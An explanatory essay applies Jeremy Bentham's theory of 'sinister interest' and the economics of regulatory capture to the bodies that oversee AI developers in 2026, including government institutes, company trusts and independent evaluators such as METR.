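# Designing AI oversight bodies that resist their members' own interests

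## What was Bentham's remedy for officials who serve themselves?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) answer to government agencies, outside organisations that test their models, and their own boards and committees. An overseer may hope for a job at the company, need its permission to continue testing, or have friends there, and any of these interests can conflict with the duty to report a problem. Such conflicts come up wherever one person holds power on behalf of others, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) made one of the fullest attempts to deal with them.

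Bentham was a jurist and political reformer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) credits him with giving utilitarianism its secular and systematic form. Utilitarians judge a law or an action by its effect on the happiness of everyone concerned. Bentham applied that test to much of what the British state did, from prisons and poor relief to the rules of evidence in court, and drew up detailed replacements for what failed it. He spent decades trying to get governments to adopt them, mostly without success, and his theory of official self-interest began as an explanation for that failure.

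### How the idea arose

As a young man, Bentham blamed bad law mainly on bad thinking. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he attributed the state of English law to lawyers' ignorance and deference to authority. He noticed that they also had incomes to protect, but he did not develop a theory from this. According to Schofield's *Utility and Democracy* (2006), the failure of his prison project probably changed his mind. Bentham had designed the panopticon, a ring of cells around a central tower from which unseen guards could watch every prisoner. Parliament passed an Act for building one in 1794, but it was never built. Earl Spencer did not want it on land he leased at Battersea, and the Grosvenor family, whose house stood close to a later site, had connections with ministers. In June 1803 Bentham heard that the Home Secretary had cited the judges' lack of enthusiasm and doubted that the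 money would be found. Bentham did not believe the explanation about the judges and thought the Grosvenors had stopped the project.

Bentham had already used the phrase "sinister interest" in 1797, when complaining about such landowners, and from 1804 he used it regularly. Schofield treats that change as the line between the earlier Bentham, who offered plans to whoever was in power, and the later radical, who wanted to change who held it. The link to the prison is a conjecture, as Schofield acknowledges. But the dates fit, and he has a good argument against the rival account that the French Revolution had already made Bentham a democrat. In 1797 or 1798, Bentham was still proposing to teach pauper children politics through a short sermon on keeping quiet and minding their own business.

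Bentham extended the idea in stages, applying it to lawyers in 1804. In *Scotch Reform*, published in 1808, he still portrayed Parliament as the lawyers' dupe. By 1809, in a work on how judges packed juries for libel trials, he had concluded that judges and politicians were acting together, because both profited from abuses and feared a free press. Liberty Fund's *Jeremy Bentham on how the interests of the many* reproduces an 1823 passage in which he finds the lawyer's sinister interest and the ruling statesman's "in the same breast".

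### What makes an interest sinister

Schofield's *Bentham on the Identification of Interests* (*Utilitas*, 1996) quotes Bentham's definition of a sinister interest. Every member of a community has a share in the interest of the whole and also a particular interest that the others do not share. The particular interest becomes sinister when the member can gain only if the rest lose. For example, a judge's liking for a good income is harmless until the rules of the court let the judge earn more by making people wait. The term describes an official's position more than their character, so an honest official can hold a sinister interest for years without acting on it, and a reformer can remove it without finding anybody guilty of anything.

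Bentham thought self-interest was more dangerous in groups than in individuals. In the 1804 manuscripts that Schofield draws on, Bentham argued that shame often restrains a person acting alone, but that members of a profession care more about their colleagues' opinion than about that of "the great public", and their colleagues' opinion supports the interest they all share.

Bentham assumed that officials would give in to self-interest because he held that, in the general run of life, people prefer their own interest to all others put together. He accepted that they also take pleasure in the happiness of others. But in drafting a constitution, he wrote, "suspicion can not possibly be carried to too high a pitch", since the drafter cannot know who will hold the office and has to plan for the worst holder. To officials who took offence, he replied that rulers make the same assumption about their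 subjects each time they attach a punishment to a crime, and he left it to them to explain why it should be less true of themselves.

Bentham drew a theory of government from this, which he set out in 1822. Government ought to aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number, but governments in fact aim at the happiness of the people who run them. A constitution therefore has to align rulers' interests with everyone else's. Bentham called this rule the "junction-of-interests prescribing principle".

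### Three kinds of aptitude, and how to secure them

Bentham set out the machinery for doing this in his *Constitutional Code*, a model constitution for any government with liberal opinions, which he left unfinished at his death. Its companion, *Official Aptitude Maximized, Expense Minimized* (1830; modern edition 1993), contains long attacks on the leading statesmen Edmund Burke, George Rose, Robert Peel and Lord Chancellor Eldon. The title was his motto for good government. "Expense" covered money and, more broadly, any harm that government does. "Aptitude" meant fitness for office, which he divided into moral, intellectual and active aptitude.

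Intellectual aptitude is knowledge plus the judgment to use it. Active aptitude is little more than turning up and doing the work. Bentham called moral aptitude "a negative quality" because officials have it when they do not sacrifice the public to themselves, whether from virtue or lack of opportunity. He came to rank it first, a change Schofield traces. In 1788 he had thought that good arrangements could easily produce honesty and that talent was scarce. By 1818 he was arguing that ability in a self-serving official makes matters worse, because a clever official robs the public more efficiently.

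Bentham called the devices that produce each aptitude "securities", and he listed six for moral aptitude. Four limit what an official can misuse, by allowing as little power, pay and control of public money as the job permits, and no titles of honour. The other two, legal punishment and exposure to public opinion, act on the official's motives. He added rules about who can dismiss an official and how many people may share a post.

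Publicity means opening what officials do, with their reasons and evidence, to public judgment. Bentham pictured the public as an informal court, the "public opinion tribunal". Tyler explains in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* that it includes anyone anywhere who takes an interest in how officials behave. This court can only think well or ill of an official, but Bentham expected its opinion to influence officials, because people do favours for those they respect and withhold them from those they do not.

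Removability, which Bentham called "dislocability", means that someone else can dismiss an official. He gave the power of dismissal to superiors and, for the highest posts, to the legislature and the electors as well, so that a chain of dependence ran from the lowest clerk up to the voting public.

Bentham wanted officials to face trial and punishment for misconduct, as well as dismissal. He considered an official fully subordinate only if a superior could threaten both punishment and dismissal. This makes sense, because dismissal alone lets a dishonest official keep the proceeds.

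Bentham wanted low pay for officials partly to save money and partly because a monarch can hand out well-paid posts in return for votes in Parliament. He saw this exchange as a routine product of the British constitution that needed no explicit bargain. He compared it to the way a household cat appears when the cat's-meat seller comes round and gets its dinner without ever having made an agreement.

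Individual responsibility means that one person holds each post. The public can then tell who made a decision, whereas the members of a board can avoid blame by pointing to one another.

Bentham proposed more specific devices for the other two aptitudes. Candidates for posts that required expertise would sit a public examination, and the examiners would publish a ranking. Those who passed could then bid for the post by offering to take less than the advertised salary or to pay a lump sum, and Bentham took a low bid as a sign that the candidate would enjoy the work. But someone who expects to profit from the office in other ways can afford to bid lowest, so the auction is only as safe as the securities for moral aptitude around it. Bentham left the final choice to the appointing minister, who would have to defend it to a public that had seen both the ranking and the bids. To encourage attendance,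 he proposed that legislators collect each day's pay from the doorkeeper as they came in, in sight of a clock, and that those who stayed away get nothing, even if they were sick.

### Taking an interest away and putting one in its place

These devices work in two ways. Separation of interest from duty keeps anyone who would gain by doing a job badly out of that job, or removes the gain. For example, Bentham wanted to exclude people who held paid Crown posts from the House of Commons. Junction of interest with duty arranges rewards and penalties so that officials gain by doing their jobs well. As early as 1778, Bentham praised a bill for hard-labour prisons that tied each governor's salary to the amount of work the prisoners did, because seeing that they worked would become the governor's interest as well as the governor's duty.

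Only "junction" is Bentham's own term, and his use of it blurs the distinction, because he joins interest to duty by removing the interest that conflicts with it. In the summary given in Schofield's article, the constitution cancels the sinister part of a ruler's interest, leaving the ruler to act only on a share in the general good. This may work for a ruler, whose share in a well-governed country is large. A minor official's share is small, so an official with nothing to gain from doing the job badly may still have very little to gain from doing it well. The case that occupied Bentham most shows this problem clearly.

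### The judge who lives on fees

In Bentham's day, English judges took fees from the people who came before them. They also set those fees and appointed people to other posts paid by fees. The more steps a lawsuit had, the more there was to collect. Bentham reckoned that for every shilling a lawyer pocketed, the client had to pay a pound (twenty shillings). Suppose a dispute over a debt needs two hearings, but the procedure allows twelve, and the judge collects a shilling for each. At Bentham's ratio, the ten needless hearings bring the judge ten shillings, cost the parties ten pounds and delay the outcome, without the judge breaking a rule. Bentham thought English judges had no use for bribes, because regular business paid better and carried no risk, and nobody could blame a particular judge for delay that the system required.

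Bentham's first remedy was to replace the fees with a salary and make taking a fee illegal. This is separation, and it means the judge earns nothing from the ten extra hearings. But Bentham had always said that lawyers wanted both profit and ease, and a fixed salary deals only with profit. It even gives the judge a new reason to do little, since the money comes in whether the court sits or not. To deal with this, he needed junction, so under the *Code* officials of every rank draw pay only for attendance. That gets the judge into the courtroom, but it does not make the judge quick or fair.

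Publicity should help to reduce delay. Bentham wanted open courts with a single judge in each and a registrar keeping the record, so the public could see who was responsible for each adjournment. Yet he had spotted a weakness in this remedy as early as 1804. A judge's reputation depended on following the established rules, and where those rules caused the delay, a judge could be slow and still be admired. The public can hold officials to account only if it has a sound standard for judging them. That is one reason Bentham paired open courts with a complete written code of law and a much simpler procedure.

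The remaining securities supplement these. The threat of dismissal or trial works against judges who are plainly corrupt or idle, but does little about a judge who faithfully follows a bad procedure. Setting the salary by auction makes a judgeship less valuable, so whoever appoints judges has less to give away to friends.

In manuscripts of 1806 that Schofield cites, Bentham allowed that payment by fee would be perfectly acceptable, even desirable, if lawyers had no power over how many occasions for a fee arose or how much work each one took. He also saw that where people could choose between courts, fees gave judges a reason to care about their reputation for justice, because a court with a bad name lost business. Fees did harm because judges were paid for each piece of work and also had a say in how many pieces there were. A reformer could fix this by removing either condition.

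Bentham also did not think that everyone's interests could be aligned with their duties. He proposed that judges give up their fees in return for compensation, but advocates had no income except fees. In those manuscripts he called the professional lawyer "an incurable and irreconcileable enemy" of the client. He sought to limit the harm advocates did, chiefly by ending the law's tolerance of false statements by lawyers and their clients, and he accepted that reform would leave many advocates poorer.

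### Did he mean an "artificial identification of interests"?

Scholars have commonly described Bentham's remedy as an "artificial identification of interests", a phrase that goes back to the historian Élie Halévy. On this reading, the interests of rulers and subjects naturally conflict, and institutions have to make them coincide. In *Bentham and the Common Law Tradition* (1986), the philosopher Gerald Postema argued that this reading was mistaken and that the standard picture of Bentham's egoism, on which people act only from narrow self-interest, had to be rejected too.

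Schofield's article replies to Postema. It accepts much of Postema's second point, agreeing that Bentham believed in sympathy and public spirit. But this richer view of human motives does not affect Bentham's design, which is meant for cases where those motives fail. Schofield also does not see aptitude as an alternative to the identification of interests. On his reading, an official's moral aptitude means that the official's interest and the community's coincide. He adds that Postema seems to treat the universal interest as something beyond the interests of particular people, whereas for Bentham it is their sum, which is why a ruler can have a selfish reason to promote it.

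The texts favour Schofield. Bentham accepted that self-sacrifice happens, but said that for the greatest happiness "not so much as a single instance of it is necessary" in the ordinary course of business. Only officials need the artifice, however, because the interests of voters taken together are the public interest. Bentham therefore wanted the chain of dismissal to end with voters. Unless those at the top already have the right interest, each overseer needs another above them.

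### Distrust of officials, trust in an official

The political theorist Jonathan Bruno, in *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), reads Bentham as wanting distrust of officials in general and trust in the particular officials who earn it. Readers could conclude instead that Bentham thought every official dishonest, because he readily accepted the charge that publicity is "a system of distrust" and answered that every good political institution rests on distrust.

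Several provisions of the *Code* fit Bruno's reading better than the harsher one. Ministers may stay in office for life, so that the public keeps the benefit of their experience, although the Prime Minister, the legislature or the electors can remove them at any time. Someone who thought all officials were knaves would have had little reason to allow this. The registers that expose misconduct also record exceptional service, which can be grounds for extra reward. Bentham also insisted on leaving officials enough power to do their jobs, which he called "the great difficulty", since the power to do right is usually also the power to do wrong. His suspicion applies when the rules are written, before anyone knows who will hold the post. Later, the public can judge officials by their records, as long as the officials didn't write those records themselves.

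## How does an industry capture its regulator?

Bentham's chain of dismissal, which ends with the voters, works only if voters notice what officials do. Twentieth-century economists who studied regulation found that voters have good reasons not to notice, while companies have equally good reasons to pay close attention. The result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public.

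### Why the industry out-organises the public

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His examples included the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it did not ask for cash because any new refiner could have claimed a share. A rule that restricts competitors is therefore worth more to the companies already in the market than a subsidy they would have to share, even when the rule costs the public twice what they gain.

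Stigler thought that voters would reject the oil quota in a direct and informed vote, but they don't get to vote on it directly. They choose a representative every few years to decide hundreds of questions, most of which hardly affect them. The quota's $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, while an oil company had millions at stake. A voter who spent a weekend studying oil policy would still have had only one vote. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries could expect all ten to back a rival, and could not count on the people who had been saved $25 to make up for that lost support.

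Companies also find it easier to act together. Everyone in a group gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so members are tempted to let others pay. In a small group, though, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to make paying worthwhile. Stigler, who took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, suggested that concentrated industries can put more into lobbying, but he called this only a "plausible conjecture".

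Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of lorries, which were taking business from the railways. Stigler found that states allowed heavier lorries where more farmers owned them, where the roads were better, and where railway journeys were longer, which meant lorries competed less with trains. These three factors accounted for half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. He also tried to predict when states would start licensing occupations such as barbers and vets. Fewer than half of those estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted the results were not robust.

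Stigler thought that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways made no more sense than criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that to get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers", but he did not explain how to do this. Bentham would have counted changing the rewards as joining interest to duty, because it takes away a reward for doing the job badly.

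The industries Stigler described wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term "corrosive capture" for the reverse, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. A developer that wants a bad test result kept quiet is seeking corrosive capture. Lobbying alone does not explain how the developer would get it, because someone who has seen the result has to decide to say nothing.

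### What silence is worth

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in final form in 1991) models a monopoly, an agency that regulates it, and a Congress that relies on the agency for information. The monopoly's costs are naturally either low or high, and only the monopoly knows which. Congress reimburses those costs and also pays the monopoly for the effort of keeping them down. A monopoly with naturally low costs can therefore pretend they are naturally high and be paid for effort it never made.

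The agency sometimes finds proof of the company's true costs. It can show this proof to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. The company therefore has a reason to pay the agency only when the agency has proof that the company's costs are low, and it will pay up to what it would lose if Congress saw that proof.

The agency receives less value than the company spends on influencing it. A bribe carries legal risk, an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than its price, and an official may feel bad about accepting either. Laffont and Tirole assume that each dollar of value to the agency costs the company 1 + λ dollars, so the agency receives 1/(1 + λ) of what the company spends. If λ is 1, the company spends two dollars to deliver one.

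The condition for honest reporting follows from comparing the overseer's two options. Let:

- G be the company's gain from silence;
- k be the share of G that the company can pass on to the overseer;
- R be the overseer's reward for reporting, compared with staying silent;
- q be the chance that someone discovers the concealment;
- F be what the overseer loses if that happens.

An overseer who stays silent can get as much as kG from the company but expects to lose qF. An overseer who reports gets R. Reporting is at least as good when R ≥ kG − qF, or:

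**R + qF ≥ kG**

Laffont and Tirole include legal sanctions in λ. The condition here puts sanctions in a separate term, because a designer can change the chance of detection without changing anything else. It keeps Laffont and Tirole's assumption that everyone is indifferent to risk, so a 10% chance of losing $100 counts the same as a certain loss of $10.

The numbers in the following two cases are invented. In the first, an inspector discovers that a small factory is leaking solvent, and reporting the leak would force the owner to spend $200,000 on repairs. In the second, an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in an AI model, and reporting it would delay the model's release and cost the developer $3 billion. In both cases, an overseer who stays silent can receive half of what the company saves, but has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $600,000.

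| | Factory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from silence (G) | $200,000 | $3 billion |
| Most the overseer can receive (kG) | $100,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Reward needed (R) | $40,000 | $1,499,940,000 |

A promotion or a bonus could provide the $40,000 reward. No public body could pay the other reward, which would be due every time an evaluator honestly reported a problem on this scale. Large rewards for bad news would also tempt evaluators to exaggerate. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can't exaggerate because it can't forge proof, but the danger of an AI model is easier to exaggerate than a cost figure.

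Keeping k at one half is unrealistic, since nobody can discreetly give an evaluator $1.5 billion. But even a thousandth of the developer's gain is $3 million, and a senior job with company shares could plausibly be worth that much. With a reward of $40,000 and an expected penalty of $60,000, the evaluator has a financial reason to be honest only if they would receive no more than 1/30,000 of the developer's gain.

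Penalties help up to a point. Suppose better records and whistleblower protection raise the chance of discovery to 50%, and the evaluator now stands to lose $2 million. The expected penalty rises to $1 million, but that plus the reward is still almost $2 million less than a $3 million job. The expected penalty cannot exceed what the evaluator has, whereas the developer's gain has no such limit. Rules on jobs, shares and gifts have to close the rest of the gap by limiting what can reach the evaluator. If they cut that amount to $1 million, the condition holds.

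### Making the stakes smaller

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce G. In their model, Congress weakens the incentives it gives a high-cost company to save money, so that a low-cost company gains less by posing as one. The drawback is that the high-cost company then makes less effort, produces less and charges more. If the AI developer's $3 billion stake comes from a 30-week delay at $100 million a week, a rule allowing a restricted release after three weeks would cut the stake to $300 million. A thousandth of that is $300,000, so the stronger penalties would be enough without any limit on jobs. But the early release would expose people sooner to some of the danger the delay was meant to prevent.

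Nobody pays a bribe in this model, because Congress adjusts the rules until bribery is not worthwhile. Laffont and Tirole therefore describe attempts at capture as only the "tip of the iceberg". The rest is the harm done by making the rules worse in order to prevent collusion, which may be large even when an agency has no scandals.

They also found that opposing lobbies need not cancel each other out. They added a group of environmentalists who want the monopoly to produce less because production pollutes. When Congress does not know the company's costs, it settles for lower output, so the environmentalists may also want the agency to hide what it knows. Congress can weaken this incentive by asking for more output when it is uninformed, but then a low-cost company gains more from pretending its costs are high. A stronger environmental lobby can therefore leave the company better off. The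 result depends heavily on the assumption that the plant cannot close, but it suggests that pressure from both sides will not necessarily lead an overseer to the right decision.

Laffont and Tirole assume in their model that Congress wants what is best for society, though they call this "clearly an oversimplification". Bentham would have objected more strongly, because he thought the people at the top were the main problem.

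### Money, jobs and threats

Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were possible but uncommon, and considered the hope of a future job more pervasive. The condition shows why this hope works so well. A job offer can be worth a great deal and is often legal, so k is high and there may be no offence to detect. The company doesn't even need to make an offer. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who warned that officers who are too tough on contractors might hurt their chances of a second career.

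In the theoretical model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), a job is a more effective reward for leniency when the hiring is public. Future regulators who see a company hire a lenient regulator learn that leniency is rewarded, which they could not learn from a secret bribe. The company can also defend the appointment by saying that it wanted the person's skills. This complicates Bentham's reliance on publicity to restrain officials, because publicity about hiring can also show them that leniency is rewarded.

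Companies can also use less direct methods, such as supporting politicians who have influence over the agency, or making an official's life easier by not criticising the agency in public. They can make threats too. Carpenter and Moss point to models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. Retaliation makes R negative. If reporting a problem would cost an evaluator a $500,000 contract, an expected penalty of $60,000 for concealing it will not keep the evaluator honest, even if the developer offers nothing.

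### Information that only the company has

Laffont and Tirole's agency hides something it knows, but a regulator can also favour a company because it knows too little. Moss and Carpenter attribute this argument to the political scientist Nolan McCarty in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same 2014 volume. In a complicated industry such as finance, regulators may have to rely on the companies for specialised knowledge, and even the most public-spirited regulator may then make decisions that look like favours. McCarty thinks the public may sometimes still be better off with such regulation than if the government banned the activity or left it alone.

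Companies can make this dependence worse by swamping an agency with complicated material that American law requires it to consider, a practice the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture." Rewards and penalties do little to solve this problem, because an overseer cannot report what it has not understood. McCarty suggests giving regulators in complex fields training and careers that depend less on the industry.

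### Seeing things the industry's way

An overseer who has the facts and takes nothing from the company can still be captured by sincerely agreeing with it. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. It works through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world", and it can produce the same decisions as a bribe. Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they know socially, see as part of their own group, or consider higher in status.

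He supports each of these with experiments. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the platoons had been formed at random. In another study, researchers gave people a trivia quiz and then labelled some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other participants offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Supermarket cashiers worked faster or slower depending on the speed of the colleagues who could see them, but only if they often shared shifts. The experiments make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how much it matters in an agency, because none of the people studied were regulators and a bargaining game is very different from a decision about bank capital.

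Finance had advantages on all three counts before the 2007–2009 crisis. People often moved between regulating banks and lobbying for them, bankers were rich and admired, and banks could keep meeting with regulators after the public had lost interest. In early 2011, the head of the US commodities regulator said at least 90% of its 475 recent meetings had probably been with larger institutions or corporations.

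Kwak does not conclude that the banks captured their regulators. Many people at the time had respectable reasons for thinking that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was corrupt. He accepts that it will usually be impossible to show that cultural capture decided the outcome.

Bentham similarly wrote in 1804 that members of a profession care more about their colleagues' opinion than the public's. But he was describing people who protect an interest they share, and Kwak's regulators may have no such interest. The honesty condition does not apply to them, because an evaluator who believes that a model is safe has nothing to conceal, so penalties for concealment have no effect. Kwak instead proposes changing how regulators think, by recruiting them from more varied backgrounds, consulting outside academics, and appointing independent "devil's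 advocates" to argue the other side.

### How much capture is there?

Capture is easy to imagine, so many people have found it without looking very hard. As an example, Carpenter and Moss cite a letter that the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that capture happened.

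Another common mistake is to infer capture from who benefits. Almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, so finding a winner doesn't show that the regulator was captured. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Large companies may therefore gain from the rule even if they had no part in creating it and it makes patients safer.

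Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone alleging capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Few cases meet this standard. Stigler had cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's role "elusive".

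The evidence for capture is weaker in other well-known cases. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence that established broadcasters persuaded the Federal Radio Commission to keep newcomers off the air in 1927, although historians had often said so. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the commission's decision. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf oil spill, and Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure on it to favour industry came from voters and their elected representatives.

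This standard is right for deciding whether to accuse an agency, but too strict for designing one. Bentham was suspicious because the drafter of a constitution cannot know who will hold office, and the same is true of someone designing an oversight body. The designer must judge what a company could offer and what an overseer might accept, and can do so before anyone has misbehaved. Kwak makes a related point about cultural capture, which is that reformers who guard only against what they can prove will stop bribes but miss every other form of capture.

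In *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the theory and evidence, Dal Bó (2006) judged that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce". Eight years later, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true, though becoming less so. Much of the newer work they describe is about why some agencies resist capture better than others. For example, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that American mine inspectors enforced the rules more aggressively after well-publicised disasters, and that changes in political leadership affected enforcement over and above the industry's influence.

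The remedy depends on how severe the capture is. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a complete replacement, and "weak" when the regulation still does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety regime brings benefits of $100 million and costs $40 million to run. If capture wastes $30 million of the benefit, the public still gains $30 million and should repair the regime. If capture wastes $70 million, the public loses $10 million and should scrap or replace it. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. But they studied mostly American government agencies, and they give much of the credit to courts that can overturn decisions, press coverage, and laws that require agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments. A private evaluator working under contract with an AI developer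 may have few of these protections.

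## Who oversees AI developers, and what do they stand to gain?

Most of the bodies that oversee AI developers in late 2026 cannot enter a company or demand its records. They see only what the developer agrees to show them, so the developer can offer or withhold access even if it pays them nothing. The table lists the main bodies and what their members could gain or lose. As with Bentham's fee-taking judge, the incentives in the last column come with the position, and listing them is not an accusation against anyone who holds it.

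| Body | Who appoints its members | Where the money comes from | Who grants access | What members could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; UK AI Security Institute | The national government | Taxpayers | Developers, by agreement | Industry jobs, continued access, the approval of political superiors |
| EU AI Office and its scientific panel | The European Commission | The EU budget | The law, for models under the EU AI Act | Industry jobs and research ties, blame for holding back European companies |
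| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Trustees own no Anthropic shares | Anthropic | Reputation, influence, good relations with the company |
| OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee | The existing board | Mainly the foundation's OpenAI shares | OpenAI, which the foundation controls | The foundation's wealth, reputation |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Their own boards and managers | Mostly donors for METR; Apollo also sells software | Developers | Access, free use of models, donations, industry jobs, reputation |
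| Paid firms such as Booz Allen | Their own managers | The client | The client | Repeat business |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The United Nations | Nobody; it reviews existing research | Reputation, research funding, the favour of home governments |

### Governments that want their own companies to win

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, leads the US government's testing of AI models. In May 2026, the government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported that officials had renegotiated agreements from Joe Biden's presidency.

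Because the process is voluntary, a company that dislikes CAISI's findings can be slower to hand over its next model, so CAISI officials have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Bentham relied on superiors to dismiss lax officials, but that works badly if the superiors prefer laxity. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. An official who delayed an American model would be getting in the way of that goal.

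European governments have similar reasons to favour a home company that they want to succeed abroad. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. They also report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies.

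A government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to be easy on them and hard on foreign ones. A severe report on a rival country's model is therefore weak evidence of an institute's independence, much weaker than a severe report on a leading company at home.

The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position than CAISI because the EU AI Act lets it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, examine the models themselves. Its officials therefore don't depend on a company's goodwill for access. They still need technical expertise, and the office pays METR, an American nonprofit, to help assess the risk that humans lose control of AI. A scientific panel of outside experts advises the office and can warn it about dangerous models. But the Commission appoints the panel and runs the office, and Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's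 president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for deregulation.

The UN's panel is the least vulnerable to pressure from developers. Its 40 experts write reports from existing research, so no company can punish them by cutting off access to an unreleased model. But this also means they know only what others have published, and some of them may still have ties to the industry.

### Boards inside the companies

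Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which separates their interest from their duty, like Bentham's remedy of paying judges a salary instead of fees. It has the same weakness as that remedy, because trustees who gain nothing from a reckless release also gain little from stopping one. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so directors and staff who own shares have a lot of money at stake in the trustees' decisions.

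OpenAI has the opposite arrangement. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and a safety committee of the foundation's board can hold back a release. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company after a 2025 restructuring. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A quarter of the company would be worth $350 billion at that valuation, and if a delayed release reduced the valuation by 10%, the foundation's stake would lose $35 billion in value.

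None of that money would go to the directors. But a foundation exists to spend money on good causes, so a conscientious director could believe that protecting the share price serves the public. This makes the interest harder to resist than a bribe, because the director need not feel guilty about it. Bentham's definition still applies if the rest of the public bears the risk of the release, whatever the director thinks of the charity's work.

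### Evaluators who take no company money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and an EU contract provides a small part of its income. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

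These rules block the most obvious way for a developer to pay its overseers. An employee who owns shares in a developer would gain if a favourable report raised the share price, and a donation from that employee could have the same effect as one from the company.

METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from AI companies. Tokens are the short pieces of text that developers use to measure and charge for the use of a model, and an evaluator that sets models long tasks needs a lot of them. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for many of its tokens if a company stopped giving them away, but it would have less money for its other work.

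For the risk assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR could not buy this access. Donors presumably value METR partly because it has the access, so METR might also lose donations if a company shut it out. In the honesty condition, the threat of being shut out makes the reward for reporting negative.

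Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the rules on money from AI companies miss the larger problem. The essay is about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies through charities to evaluators, and describes staff moving among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, advised OpenAI and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to an environmental inspector with the same connections to BP and Shell.

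Like Bentham, Bak-Coleman objects to the structure and does not accuse anyone of bad intentions. The connections are good evidence that evaluators have interests, but they don't show how those interests affect a report. The interests may also conflict. A donor who invested early in an AI company wants it to prosper, but may also fund evaluators out of fear of what the company is building.

Personal ties raise a similar problem. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR, which took part in the investigation, said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety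 officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models. That is a fair defence of hiring them, but such hiring also brings in the shared background and friendships that Kwak thinks lead regulators to see things the industry's way.

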